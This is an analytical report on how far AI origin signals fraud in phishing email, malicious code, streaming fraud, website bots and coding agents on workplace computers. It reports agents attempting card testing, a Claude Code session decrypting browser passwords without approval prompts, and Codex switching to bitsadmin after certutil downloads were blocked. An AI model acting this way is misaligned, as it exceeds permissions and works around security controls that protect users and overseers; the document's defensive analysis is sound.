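Universities and conferences look for AI-written text partly because using AI can itself break their rules, but no such rule stops a company from drafting its invoices with a chatbot. An investigator who treats AI origin as a warning sign of fraud or attack therefore assumes that criminals use AI much more than honest people do. The accuracy of that assumption has differed greatly between email, computer code and music.

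### From bad grammar to suspicious polish

For decades, people learned to recognise phishing (email that tries to trick them into giving up a password or money) by its spelling mistakes. The mistakes were a rarity-based signal, because banks seldom misspell words in their letters. Chatbots then made correct spelling easy for attackers. *What AI Can’t Hide When It Writes a Phishing Email* (2026), from KnowBe4, which sells security training, calls the advice to look for spelling mistakes obsolete.

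Good spelling is no longer a reason to trust a message, but obvious errors can still help identify phishing. *Phishing Trends Report* (Baker and Cartier, 2026) found that cheap phishing kits with obvious errors remained dominant until the end of 2025. A misspelled message supposedly from a bank may even be stronger evidence of fraud than before, since honest senders also use AI to correct their spelling.

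Some defenders then began to treat signs of AI writing as a warning of spam or phishing. *The email Turing Test* (2024), from the email security company Barracuda, observed that many people were receiving "overly polished" messages and proposed AI authorship as an indicator for spam and phishing filters. Barracuda was building a detector for this purpose, although it recognised that AI also helps honest people who write in a second language. *How ChatGPT Upended Email* (2024), from Mimecast, another email security company, told analysts to look for phrases such as "delve deeper into this". As late as November 2025, the university UBC listed signs of AI writing in its advice, *Phishing Detection Techniques in the Age of Generative AI*.

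### How much email AI writes

Security companies have published several estimates of how much fraudulent email AI writes, and almost none for honest email.

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) gives the most careful estimate of AI use in email attacks, from a study with researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago. The team measured their detector's errors on emails from before ChatGPT's release. They counted ordinary spam separately from business email compromise, in which a criminal typically asks a senior employee for a bank transfer.

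| Emails examined | Period | Share with signs of AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | April 2025 | 51% | Barracuda |
| Business email compromise | April 2025 | 14% | Barracuda |
| Phishing that employees reported | November 2025 | 4% | Baker and Cartier |
| Phishing that employees reported | December 2025 | 56% | Baker and Cartier |
| Phishing that employees reported | January 2026 | 40% | Baker and Cartier |
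| Phishing attacks | Six months, reported June 2026 | 86% | KnowBe4 |
| Honest and malicious email together | January 2022 to March 2025 | Up to 10% in a month | Mimecast |

The estimates for attacks vary partly because they cover different emails. Baker and Cartier, of the security training company Hoxhunt, studied phishing that had already got past the filters. Their signs of AI included rounded buttons, emojis, polished grammar and neat labels in the email's underlying code. A legitimate newsletter can have all of these, so the 56% is the share of phishing that resembled an AI-made template. A few large holiday campaigns could account for much of the jump in December. KnowBe4 doesn't explain how it arrived at 86%, and the "some level of AI assistance" it counted could mean anything from one corrected sentence to a complete attack.

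Mimecast's figure comes closest to measuring AI use in ordinary email. The company ran its own detector on a sample of 2,000 emails a month, but it did not separate honest from malicious messages, and the data stop in March 2025. Estimates for other business writing from about that time are similar. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by late 2024 AI had helped write about 18% of the text in consumers' financial complaints and just under 10% of the text in small firms' job postings.

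The only data for 2026 come from surveys of people. Exclaimer's *AI is creating a trust gap in American business email* reports that 65% of 1,000 American adults used AI in some part of their communications, including 20% who used it for grammar and spelling. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that 52% of American workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, but only 15% did so daily. Neither survey measures the share of emails written with AI, because a worker who has AI rewrite one message a week counts the same as one who has it write everything. The share of honest email written with AI is probably well above 10% by now, but none of these studies measured it.

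The table below holds the attackers' shares at Barracuda's figures for April 2025 and varies the honest share.

| Honest email written with AI | Likelihood ratio for spam | Likelihood ratio for business email compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25.5 | 7.0 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| 14% | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 0.56 |
| 51% | 1.0 | 0.27 |

If Mimecast's 10% was roughly right for honest email, AI writing was still a fair clue to spam in the spring of 2025 but nearly useless for detecting business email compromise. Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails, 100 of which attempt this fraud. A perfect AI detector would flag 14 of those and 9,990 honest messages, so its precision would be 0.14%, against a base rate of 0.10%. Criminals have probably increased their use of AI since then, which would raise the ratio of the AI-written share of malicious email to that of honest email. But once a quarter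 of honest email is AI-written, that ratio cannot exceed 4, even if criminals write every message with AI.

### What still gives a phishing email away

AI has changed the wording of these emails more than the fraud itself. Barracuda found that AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than human-written ones, but were no more urgent. In Baker and Cartier's samples, the emails still asked the reader to click a link, open an attachment or reply. CIO Dive reported Verizon's finding that AI-generated text in malicious emails had doubled in a year while the rate of successful phishing breaches stayed stable. A filter that looks for the request, the link or the forged sender therefore remains nearly as effective when the prose improves.

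Readers have partly made the same adjustment. In a survey by Exclaimer, which sells email signature software, 40% of Americans said that full contact details made a business email feel trustworthy, and 35% named an address on a company's domain. But contact details are as easy to fake as good prose. KnowBe4 recommends checking the web address of any login page and confirming unusual requests through another channel. Web addresses need careful reading because some attackers now build fake login pages on legitimate website-building services, whose good reputation helps the pages get past filters.

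Careless attackers also leave traces of their conversation with the chatbot. KnowBe4 found an extortion email that began with "Here is the message formatted and divided into sections". Wescott's *Using AI signals within malicious email for attack detection and threat hunting* lists comments from the hidden code of scam emails, such as "Styles removed as requested". An honest marketer in a hurry could leave either of these in an email, so they will become weaker evidence of an attack as marketers use chatbots more. Another comment on Wescott's list reminded the sender to change a test address "before sending to live targets". This is much stronger evidence because it reveals the email's purpose. Apart from attackers, only companies that test their own staff with fake phishing have much reason to write it.

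Wescott, who writes for the email security company Sublime, treats signs of AI as support for other evidence. He notes that most AI-generated content is harmless and that a useful sign may disappear from attacks within weeks or months. His suggested search flags a message only if it has at least two of ten AI-style features, such as gradient-filled buttons and placeholder links, and a separate classifier judges that the text is trying to steal a password. The classifier reduces false alarms as legitimate AI use spreads, because a shop's AI-designed newsletter may have all ten features without asking for a password. Wescott gives no error rates for the search, so it is unclear how much the AI features add to the classifier.

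### Attack code that looks machine-written

On 18 August 2025, Microsoft detected a phishing campaign whose attachment was named to look like a PDF but was an SVG, an image format that can contain programs. Microsoft's *AI vs AI detecting an AI obfuscated phishing campaign* (2025) explains that the code began with invisible parts of a business dashboard. The attackers had encoded the malicious instructions as a long string of words such as "revenue" and "shares", which a script decoded when somebody opened the file. The script then sent the victim to a web page that would very likely have led to a fake login form.

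This disguise was new to Microsoft's analysts, who suspected that an AI model had helped to write it. They put the question to Security Copilot, Microsoft's own AI tool, which judged this highly likely and named five features:

- long, descriptive names with random endings, such as "processBusinessMetricsf43e08"
- a highly modular, over-engineered structure with similar blocks of logic
- wordy, generic comments in formal business language
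- methods of disguise that were thorough but formulaic
- technically correct elements that the file did not need

An AI tool's assessment is weak evidence of who wrote the code, and Microsoft says only that the attackers "likely" used AI. Even if the tool was right, programming teams also ask their members to use descriptive names, separate modules and plentiful comments. These features are suspicious only if ordinary programs rarely have them in this exaggerated form.

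AI now writes a great deal of ordinary code. *Who is using AI to code* (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions and applied it to 80 million GitHub contributions. By December 2024, AI was writing an estimated 30.1% of the Python functions from contributors in the United States. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted only proposed changes that bore traces of AI coding agents. Their average share across repositories, weighted by each repository's number of regular contributors, rose from 10.3% in the first quarter of 2026 to 16.8% in the second. In the second quarter, these changes contained 22.5% of the submitted lines. The true share of AI-assisted work must be higher, because code that a programmer copies from a chatbot leaves no such trace.

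Some companies use AI for much more of their coding. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites Google's 2026 statement that AI generated 75% of its new code and engineers approved it. In late 2024 the figure was just over a quarter. At the payments company Stripe, agents produce more than 1,300 accepted changes a week that contain no human-written code.

If 30% of honest code is AI-written, malicious code can be at most 3.3 times as likely to be AI-written, even if attackers write everything with AI. If 75% of honest code is AI-written, the maximum likelihood ratio is 1.33. An analyst who finds an unfamiliar program on a Google engineer's computer therefore learns almost nothing about whether it is malicious from the fact that a model wrote it.

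A mail filter, however, compares an SVG attachment with the other legitimate SVG attachments people send, most of which are presumably logos and charts with little or no program code. Verbose, machine-written scripts may still be very rare among them. This cannot be determined from the measurements of GitHub or Google, so a company would have to count the features in its own incoming mail.

Microsoft blocked the campaign without needing to know whether the attackers had used AI. Its filter caught the emails because they had the same address as sender and recipient, with the real targets hidden in the blind-copy field, and because the attachment's name imitated a PDF. The script also hid how it worked and led to a domain with known links to phishing, where the site tracked its visitors. According to Microsoft, the attackers' use of AI affected none of these signals. Microsoft also suggested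 that AI's verbose names and redundant logic could become signals, but that would work only for file types in which these traits are rare among honest senders.

Code comments can be more useful when they describe what the code does. On a fake Google billing page, KnowBe4's analysts found scripts with comments in Chinese explaining how the code avoided security scanners, and one in English identifying the Telegram channel that received the stolen data. Such comments would be incriminating whether a person or an AI wrote them. KnowBe4 also proposes using traces of AI to group attacks that come from the same source. Honest programmers' use of AI has little effect on this method, since attacks are compared only with each other, but it will become less reliable as unrelated attackers get similar code from the same models.

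### AI music and fake listeners

Music is the field where AI origin still works well as a mark of fraud. The streaming service Deezer has run a detector for fully AI-generated tracks since the beginning of 2025. That August, it was receiving nearly 30,000 such tracks a day, about 20% of all uploads (GBH, *AI generated music is here to stay*, 2025). The daily number had reached 75,000 by April 2026 (Music Business Worldwide, *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*) and nearly 90,000 by October, more than half of all uploads on peak days (Wendel, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, 2026).

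Wendel, writing for Deezer, puts fully AI-generated music at between 1% and 3% of streams, and reports that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Fraudsters inflate the number of plays, often with automated accounts, to collect royalties. An investigator who suspected fraud in a randomly chosen stream of an AI track could therefore have been right up to 85% of the time.

That precision depends on AI tracks having few genuine listeners. Suppose 85 of every 100 streams of AI tracks are fraudulent and 15 are genuine. If genuine streams grew tenfold to 150 and fraudulent streams stayed at 85, the fraudulent share would fall to 36%. The last column of the table assumes that AI tracks now make up 2% of all streams and that other listening stays the same.

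| Growth in genuine listening to AI tracks | Fraudulent share of AI streams | AI tracks' share of all streams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 2.0% |
| Twofold | 74% | 2.3% |
| Fivefold | 53% | 3.2% |
| Tenfold | 36% | 4.6% |
| Fiftyfold | 10% | 14.6% |

AI origin would lose most of its precision as a signal of fraud even if AI music remained a small share of streams. After tenfold growth, less than 5% of all streams would be of AI music, but nearly two in three suspicions based on AI origin would be wrong.

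Deezer's "up to 85%" is a maximum, and it applies to streams, so it doesn't show how many tracks or uploaders are fraudulent. A few operators could be responsible for most of the fake plays while thousands of hobbyists upload songs that nobody hears, although Deezer considers it evident that people upload these tracks mainly for fraud. The detector also covers only fully AI-generated music. GBH reported in 2025 that the detector recognised only songs from certain tools, but Deezer says it has since become better at detecting music from unfamiliar ones.

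Deezer also helps keep genuine listening to AI tracks low by leaving them out of its recommendations, and by the end of 2026 it plans to let users remove them from search results. As a side effect, the streams that remain are a more useful sign of fraud, much as a company that blocks a cloud service its staff don't need makes honest use rare and any remaining use more suspicious. A streaming service that recommended AI songs like any others would probably find that a smaller share of their streams was fraudulent, even with the same number of fraudsters.

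Deezer withholds royalties from streams when it detects manipulation of any kind, whether a person or a model made the track. Because this test does not depend on AI origin, it should keep working if AI music finds an audience.

### Honest use in each field

On the same assumption that AI tracks account for 2% of streams, genuine plays of AI music make up only about 0.3% of listening on Deezer. This is the adoption rate that matters for detecting streaming fraud, and it has little to do with how many people use AI. In the *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 84% of 9,000 people in eight countries had used AI at least a few times, and 49% used it every week. Many of them presumably have AI improve their emails, yet very few of their streams on Deezer are of AI songs. AI origin can therefore be a strong clue that streams are fake but a poor clue that an email is fraudulent, even at the same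 level of general AI use.

Even in music, AI origin is a better sign of fraud in a stream than in an account. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had a fully AI-generated track in their playlists, although 74% of surveyed streaming users believed they had none. A rule that flagged every account with an AI track would therefore flag most of these new users, while a rule that flagged individual streams of AI tracks would still find mostly fraud.

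## AI agents on websites and the detection of bots

A bot is a program that visits a website without a person operating it, such as the automated accounts that inflate plays on streaming services. Websites were detecting bots long before chatbots existed, and on some pages they could treat almost any bot as an attacker. AI agents make that assumption less reliable, because an agent that books a flight for its owner is also a bot.

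### How a website recognises a bot

A website can examine the requests it receives, and it can run a script in the visitor's browser that records what happens on the page. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, and other researchers describe several traces that bots leave:

- Network address: many bots connect from rented servers, while most people connect from homes, offices or phones. Sites also keep lists of addresses with a bad record.
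- Connection set-up: before encryption begins, the visitor's software sends a list of the encryption methods it supports. The list and its order vary from program to program.
- Browser traits: a script can read the screen size, fonts, plug-ins and time zone, and look for combinations that ordinary computers don't have.
- Speed: a bot may fill in a long form faster than a person could read it.
- Movement: a person's pointer travels across the page, while a bot's may jump straight to the button.

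Sites also set puzzles called CAPTCHAs, which are meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. AI can now solve many of them, and some attackers pay people to solve the rest.

None of these traces is harmful. Search engines have always used bots to read public pages, but they have no reason to log in or pay. According to Transmit Security's *Blinded by the AI Agent* (2025), banks and retailers look for bots because bots are often behind fraud. In credential stuffing, a program tries stolen usernames and passwords until some open an account. In carding, a program tests stolen card numbers at a checkout to find which still work. Both crimes take many attempts, so criminals automate them. An honest customer needs to log in and pay only once, so until recently they had little reason to automate either.

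The more common fraud is, the longer a bot remains a good sign of it. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) puts carding attempts at 0.37% of checkout traffic and attempts to take over accounts at 3.37% of login traffic for its typical customer in 2025. The company sells bot detection and uses its own systems to classify attacks. The table is based on these rates and on the assumptions that attackers always use bots and that the site recognises every bot.

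| Honest visits made by agents | Share of bots at checkout that are carding | Share of bots at login that are attempting a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | 79% | 97% |
| 1% | 27% | 78% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 26% |

In the first row, 100,000 visits to a checkout include 370 carding attempts and about 10 honest agents, so a shop that blocks every bot makes few mistakes. By the third row there are nearly 1,000 honest agents, and most of the bots the shop blocks are acting for customers. The signal stays useful longer at the login page, where attacks are nine times as common, and at shops that attract many criminals. At one such shop, where carding made up 10.65% of checkout traffic, more than half of the bots would still be carding in the last row.

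### Counting agents

Placing a real shop in this table requires knowing what share of its honest checkouts agents make, but the best-known statistics measure traffic instead. The same report (HUMAN Security, 2026) found that traffic from AI agents grew by 7,851% in 2025, to about 80 times its earlier volume, though the company acknowledges that the growth started from a very low base. In December 2025, agents still produced only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic. Most of the rest came from crawlers that collect training data and scrapers that fetch current information for AI products.

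Product and search pages accounted for 77% of the agents' activity, account pages for 8.8%, login pages for 5% and checkout for 2.31%. The checkout figure does not show how many agents reach a shop's checkout or what share of its checkouts they carry out.

The denominators are easy to confuse. MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026) quotes Solomon, of HUMAN Security, as saying that about 2% of the online traffic the company observed came from agents. But the report's 1.7% is a share of AI-driven traffic only. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) cites an estimate by the website security and performance company Cloudflare that AI bots accounted for 8.7% of web-page traffic in 2025. If that also held for HUMAN Security's customers, agents would have made up about 0.15% of all traffic, less than a tenth of the share Solomon gave. The share has probably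 risen since, though a PitchBook analyst told Fortune (2026) in July that much information about bot traffic was still missing.

In its *Bad Bot Report* (2026), Thales, which sells bot detection, puts bots at 53% of web traffic in 2025 (40% bad bots and 13% good ones). For the first time, it describes AI agents as a third category alongside good and bad bots, and it observes that automation which once looked anomalous is "increasingly treated as expected behavior". This change in the baseline weakens signals that depend on automation being rare.

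The 53% depends heavily on whose websites are counted. Fastly, another company that delivers and protects web traffic, put bots at 29% in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Manila Times' *Bots account for 29% of web traffic in Q3 2025, report says* (2026). Thales counts AI traffic only when the software identifies itself or sets off a security rule, so an agent that looks like an ordinary browser would not appear as AI. Thales also reports that AI-driven attacks grew 12.5-fold in 2025, but it notes in a footnote that it expanded its coverage of AI bots that year, so some of the growth may come from better counting.

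Thales also reports that 10.8% of sessions by AI fetchers, which act in response to a user's prompt, set off rules for detecting bad bots. It takes this as a sign that AI traffic is starting to behave like malicious automation. But the figure doesn't distinguish such traffic from possible false alarms, in which honest assistants set off rules written when only attackers behaved that way, or from possible impostors using an assistant's name.

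### Half a percentage point

The most quoted claim in HUMAN Security's report is that the rates of benign and malicious automation differ by only half of one percent. The figure compares how common the two are, but it is easily mistaken for a measure of how alike they are because it follows a passage explaining that a shopping assistant and a fraud operation can behave in the same way. The company's sales guide, *The CISO’s Guide to AI and Agentic Traffic* (2026), encourages this misreading by leaving out the word "rate": "0.5% separates benign from malicious automation". PPC Land, a trade publication, reported that the gap was "narrowing", which a figure for a single year cannot show.

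As worded, the report's claim compares how common the two kinds of automation are. Being almost equally common doesn't make them hard to tell apart.

Even if the claim compares how common benign and malicious bot traffic are, it is incomplete without the two rates. If they were 0.1% and 0.6%, one kind would be six times as common as the other. Solomon told MediaPost that about half of the traffic the company sees comes from machines. If all of that is either benign or malicious, the claim would mean that each kind makes up about a quarter of traffic, and that a bot is about as likely to be malicious as not. Thales's figures imply that 75% of bots are bad, and Fastly's that 88% are unwanted. These companies protect different websites, and "unwanted" covers more than "malicious", so there is no single base rate that a site could use.

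If malicious traffic and legitimate bots each made up a quarter of visits, a third of legitimate visits would be automated, and the likelihood ratio for "this visitor is a bot" could be at most 3. That figure is an average across all pages. Much of the malicious traffic is scraping, in which bots copy prices or articles in bulk, so the average is a poor guide to checkout pages.

### Telling agents from people

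To test how similarly visitors behave, Wang and colleagues built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop and post in a forum. They ran seven AI agents through these tasks about 1,000 times each and had 56 students do the same tasks on their own computers. A classifier that used only browser traits often confused the agents with one another, because several of them ran in the same kind of browser on the same machines. A classifier that used typing, scrolling and mouse movement made almost no mistakes.

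Some agents pasted text into a form or filled the field directly. Others pressed keys 1 to 10 milliseconds apart, far faster and more evenly than any of the students. The agents also scrolled in jumps. The classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection detected one. This comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on the same agents doing the same tasks. The researchers expect that future agents may behave more like people.

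Fayolle and colleagues tested six agents against common defences between January and May 2026. Some got past every defence, but all six still differed from human visitors when traits of the network connection, the request and the browser were combined. Tools meant to hide an agent often made it more conspicuous. The human data came from the researchers' own computers, which can't represent the variety of real visitors.

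So websites can probably still recognise most agents if they look closely enough. But neither study tested whether sites could tell an honest customer's agent from a criminal's. The traces used in the studies offer little help with that, since a given agent will type at the same speed for either user. As with AI-written text, even perfect detection of agents would be a poor way to find misuse once many honest people used them.

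### Eleven cards on one account

Fraud leaves its own traces. In *Emerging Signs of AI-Agent Abuse*, a HUMAN Security case study, Kaiserman, Kaye and colleagues (2025) describe an agent they identified as Perplexity's Comet browser. Over two days, it tried to add eleven different credit cards to one retail account and attempted six payments, some seconds apart. The card payments all failed, and the agent finally completed a purchase with the account's loyalty points.

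The researchers are right to call this "potential" carding, because they do not establish who was instructing the agent. The card payments failed because HUMAN Security's own software blocked them. An honest customer whose payment fails may also try another card, although few have eleven to try.

The number of cards tried at a checkout should therefore remain a good signal as agents spread. Suppose a shop has 100,000 checkouts, of which 100 are carding attempts with ten or more cards, all made by bots. Twenty honest customers also try that many cards. An alarm triggered by ten or more cards has a precision of 83%. An alarm triggered by any bot has a precision of 50% if 0.1% of honest customers use agents, and 0.17% if 60% do. The card alarm's precision is 83% in both cases, provided that agents don't lead honest customers to try more cards.

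Other parts of the pattern will be less reliable signals. Kaiserman and colleagues also found the short gaps between payment attempts suspicious because ordinary shoppers take longer. An honest customer's agent, told to fix a payment problem, might retry just as quickly. Carders can also respond to a limit on cards per account by spreading the cards over many accounts, but they then need more accounts, and the shop can look for links between them.

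The same distinction applies to other abuse that Thales describes. Airlines see bots that check fares far more often than customers normally do, but a legitimate agent looking for a cheap flight may do this too. At a health insurer, bots repeatedly triggered login codes by text message, which cost the insurer about $300,000 in 20 days. Analysts noticed a surge in messages, many of them to regions where the insurer didn't usually have customers. A customer's agent has no reason to send codes to those regions, so the destinations would remain suspicious even if every customer used an agent.

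Websites could not count on the agents to refuse such work, at least in 2025. hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025) reports that common browser agents attempted nearly everything when tested on 20 kinds of abuse, including card testing. hCaptcha sells bot protection, and the agents have changed since those tests.

### Names that anyone can copy

An honest bot can help a website detect it by identifying itself in the user-agent header, a line of text that a web request can carry to name the software making it. When ChatGPT fetches a page for a user, for example, it sends the name "ChatGPT-User". But the sender writes this line, so any program can use the same name.

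HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) compared two weeks of requests that used the names of 16 AI crawlers and scrapers with the network information that the AI companies publish, and found that 5.7% were fake. About one in six requests that used the name ChatGPT-User were fake, or 2 million a day alongside 10 million real ones. Nearly all the fakes came from the Microsoft cloud network that OpenAI uses, and some came from addresses just outside OpenAI's official ranges. A site that checked only which network a request came from would have let them in.

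Many sites may not even check that. DataDome, which also sells bot detection, sent requests under false agent names to about 700,000 popular websites, and most of them returned the page as usual. Some of those sites would presumably have shown the page to any visitor, so the test doesn't prove that the false name helped.

Names are no better for recognising bots that pose as people. In Thales's data, 41% of bad-bot traffic carried the Chrome browser's name. Legitimate agents can also look like Chrome, because many run in a real browser built on the same code. According to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025), Comet also appears to fetch pages from the user's own computer, so its requests come from an ordinary home IP address.

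### How an agent signs its requests

Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, replaces the copyable name with a digital signature. It uses a pair of keys: a private key that creates signatures and a public key that can check them but not create them. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the procedure:

1. The agent's operator creates the two keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one at a web address, usually a standard location on its own domain.
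2. When the agent wants a page, it assembles the facts to be signed. These include the name of the website, the address where the public key is kept, the time of signing and the time at which the signature expires.
3. It signs these facts with the private key and adds three headers to the request. One holds the signature, one lists what the signature covers, and one gives the address of the public key.
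4. The website, or a security company working for it, fetches the public key from that address or uses a copy that it saved earlier.
5. It checks the signature against the request. If anyone has changed one of the signed facts, or made the signature with a different private key, the check fails.
6. The website decides whether to allow, limit or block the request.

An impostor can still copy the address in step 3, but cannot produce a signature that matches the key published there. Castle, another company in this field, published a signed request from OpenAI's agent. The signature also covered the page's path and expired after one hour, within the 24-hour limit that the draft standard recommends.

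OpenAI signs its agent's requests, and Shopify announced in May 2026 that it signs its bots' requests too, according to CHEQ. Google began signing requests in June, but it signs only some of its agent's requests and advises websites to keep checking addresses and names, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. Cloudflare, Akamai and Amazon Web Services all check signatures for the websites they protect. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, adopted the signing proposal as a working-group draft in September 2026 but has not yet approved it as a standard, according to specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*.

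### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the request. Meunier and Major warn that a signature doesn't establish who runs the agent, whether its purpose is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. A criminal can register a domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly.

A criminal can also use a well-known agent. If OpenAI's agent signs all its requests, it signs them for someone using stolen cards as well as for a family buying shoes. The signature is strong evidence that a request came from OpenAI's agent, but it is no evidence of whether the customer is honest, because every user's requests carry it. In the case of the eleven cards, the analysts had already identified the agent as Comet, and confirming this would not have shown whose cards they were. Kaiserman and colleagues also conclude that "a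 verified agent can still be misused."

Some security products give signatures more weight than this. AWS (2025) announced that its web firewall "automatically allows verified AI agent traffic". DataDome tells customers that signatures help prevent "fraudulent behavior", but they help prevent impersonation, not carding. Akamai checks the signature and lets each customer choose what to do with the request.

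The signature may also cover less of the request than a website's owner assumes. If it covers only the website's name, anyone who copies it can attach it to a request for a different page, or to a form with different contents, until it expires. The draft doesn't require agents to sign the contents of forms. It also provides no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The agent's operator can remove the key from its published list, but a website that saved the old list will accept the thief's signatures until it fetches the new list.

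A missing signature is not a warning sign either, because people's browsers don't sign their requests and many honest agents don't yet. Wang and colleagues point out that the system is voluntary, so an operator with something to hide can leave out the signature and try to pass as a person.

Signing is most useful to a website that also limits what agents may do. Kaiserman and colleagues suggest letting agents browse and compare prices but not change passwords, add payment methods or drain an account's balance. A shop with such a rule could have stopped the agent when it tried to add the first new card, without judging whether its user was a thief. The rule would also inconvenience honest customers, who would have to add new cards themselves, and it works only on agents the shop can recognise.

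## Coding agents on workplace computers

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Cursor, works on its user's own computer, usually with all of that person's permissions, whereas a shopping agent can do only what the website allows. The coding agent opens files, runs commands, installs software and tries another method when one fails. An intruder who takes over a computer does many of the same things, and security companies have spent years writing rules to detect this behavior.

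### How endpoint detection reads a chain of events

Endpoint detection software watches the programs on a computer and blocks or reports behaviour typical of attacks. It records which program started which and what each one did, because intruders often use programs that come with the operating system, and checking files for known malware doesn't catch this.

Suppose an employee opens an invoice in Word. Word starts PowerShell, a Windows program for running commands, and PowerShell downloads a file and runs it. Both programs are genuine Microsoft software, but a security rule can still flag this chain because Word seldom needs to start PowerShell. If a programmer opens PowerShell and types the same download command, the rule doesn't fire because Word didn't start PowerShell.

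Other rules depend more on the action, such as reading stored passwords, than on the program that began the chain. Browsers encrypt saved passwords and the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. On Windows, they can do this with the Data Protection API, which will also decrypt the data for programs running under the same user's account. Browsers need to decrypt this data constantly, but few other programs do. An intruder who decrypts it can get into the victim's accounts, so a rule that flags other programs for doing so could catch serious attacks with few false alarms.

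Downloads can be revealing for a similar reason. Employees normally use a browser to download files from the web. Two tools included with Windows can also do this: certutil, which manages security certificates, and bitsadmin, which manages background transfers. Intruders like these tools because they are already on the computer and are signed by Microsoft, while most employees have never heard of them. The Hacker News (2026) lists both kinds of behaviour among the signals that defenders have long treated as strong.

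However, the strength of a download signal has always depended on the computer. Elastic, which was adjusting two of its rules in June 2026, explains that rules about curl and wget, two common download tools, raise many false alarms on cloud servers. Attackers use these tools after a break-in, but the servers also use them all day to install packages and fetch finished software. On an ordinary office laptop, a certutil download was probably rare until people began running agents there.

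### A week of alarms at Sophos

*When AI agents look like attackers*, published by the security company Sophos in July 2026, examines seven days of alarms in June on customers' Windows computers. Sophos selected the alarms set off by programs that an AI agent had started, directly or through other programs. It counted computers rather than alarms, so an agent that repeated a blocked command fifty times on one machine did not inflate the result.

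Credential access, such as reading stored passwords, accounted for 56.2% of hits on Sophos rules that block an action, and execution, such as running scripts in suspicious ways, accounted for 28.8%. Sophos also has silent rules, which only record an event. The largest groups of hits on those rules were evading detection (38.5%), command and control (34.0%) and execution (11.1%). Agents set off these rules by making network calls, starting other programs and writing commands in patterns that attackers also use.

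One rule accounted for 42.6% of the blocked credential access. It fires when a program decrypts a browser's stored credentials through the Data Protection API. Sophos's example involves GStack, a widely used pack of agent skills that includes one for operating a browser. Claude Code started a command shell, which started the skill's own program, which started Node.js, which started PowerShell. PowerShell then decrypted a piece of browser data and passed it back up the chain.

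Sophos considers this almost certainly benign, because the agent was automating a browser session. But a password thief could run the same PowerShell command, and Sophos thinks the rule fired correctly.

In another session, which looks more worrying, Claude Code closed a browser's processes, ran a Python script named "decrypt_wp_pass.py" that read stored browser data, and listed the entries in the Windows credential store. Someone had started it with the "dangerously-skip-permissions" option, which lets it act without asking for approval. According to Sophos, listing the credential store entries would be enough on its own for one of its analysts to investigate.

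The other main example is a task that went wrong. To install Python, Codex tried to download it from python.org, the language's official site.

| Time | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47:35 | certutil | Blocked |
| 06:47:36 | certutil, saving the file somewhere else | Blocked |
| 06:57:44 | Several more variations on certutil | Blocked |
| 06:57:47 | bitsadmin | Blocked by a different rule |

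Nobody had told Codex to use either tool. Switching tools after being blocked used to suggest a human attacker, because a simple script would have stopped or repeated the same attempt. Sophos reports that harmless agents now do it routinely.

An agent with a difficult task can set off several rules within minutes, much as an intruder would. This may matter more than a noisy rule about certutil, because defenders often rely on combinations of alarms when each one is weak. At the supercomputing facility, for example, unusual combinations distinguished the successful attacks. In this case the official download site pointed to an innocent explanation, although attackers sometimes install Python too.

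Some of the blocked actions remain unexplained. Cursor tried to write a script into the Windows startup folder, whose contents run whenever the user logs in. The script's name suggested a link to an application called EZConvert, but Sophos did not have the script's contents and could not confirm its purpose. In another 4.1% of the blocking hits, agents tried to run programs with poor reputation scores. None of the programs Sophos examined appeared malicious. A program may score poorly only because few computers have run it, which would be true of anything an agent had just written.

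### What the percentages leave out

The 56.2% is a share of only the blocking hits that involved agents, so it doesn't show that agents caused most credential alarms or that most agents read passwords. Sophos didn't publish how many real attacks set off each rule that week, so readers can't calculate a rule's precision. They also can't calculate how often legitimate agents set off a rule, because Sophos didn't publish how many computers ran them.

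The counts behind the percentages may also be small. Sophos divides the blocked credential access among four rules, with shares of 42.6%, 36.2%, 12.8% and 8.5%. Counts of 20, 17, 6 and 4 (47 in total) would give exactly these figures. The published shares by type of behaviour fit a total of 73, with 41 for credential access. Larger totals could produce the same percentages, but the close fit in both cases suggests dozens of computers rather than thousands.

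Sophos's one week of data can't show a trend, although Sophos wrote that the shift "is not large yet, but the trend line is clear." Sophos also calls the study a first pass. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026), from the security company Intezer, offers better evidence. It reports that alerts triggered by AI tools made up only 0.43% of all alerts in the workplaces it studied, but their share rose by 685% between February and June 2026. These alerts also cover staff who sign in to consumer AI tools with company accounts, so they do not measure coding agents alone.

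Sophos has also counted real attacks, but in different data. In the year to 29 June 2026, 86 of its investigations were tagged as involving AI, and a review confirmed 34 of them (40%) as adversarial activity. The 40% figure doesn't measure the precision of the rules in the June study, because analysts had already taken up these cases.

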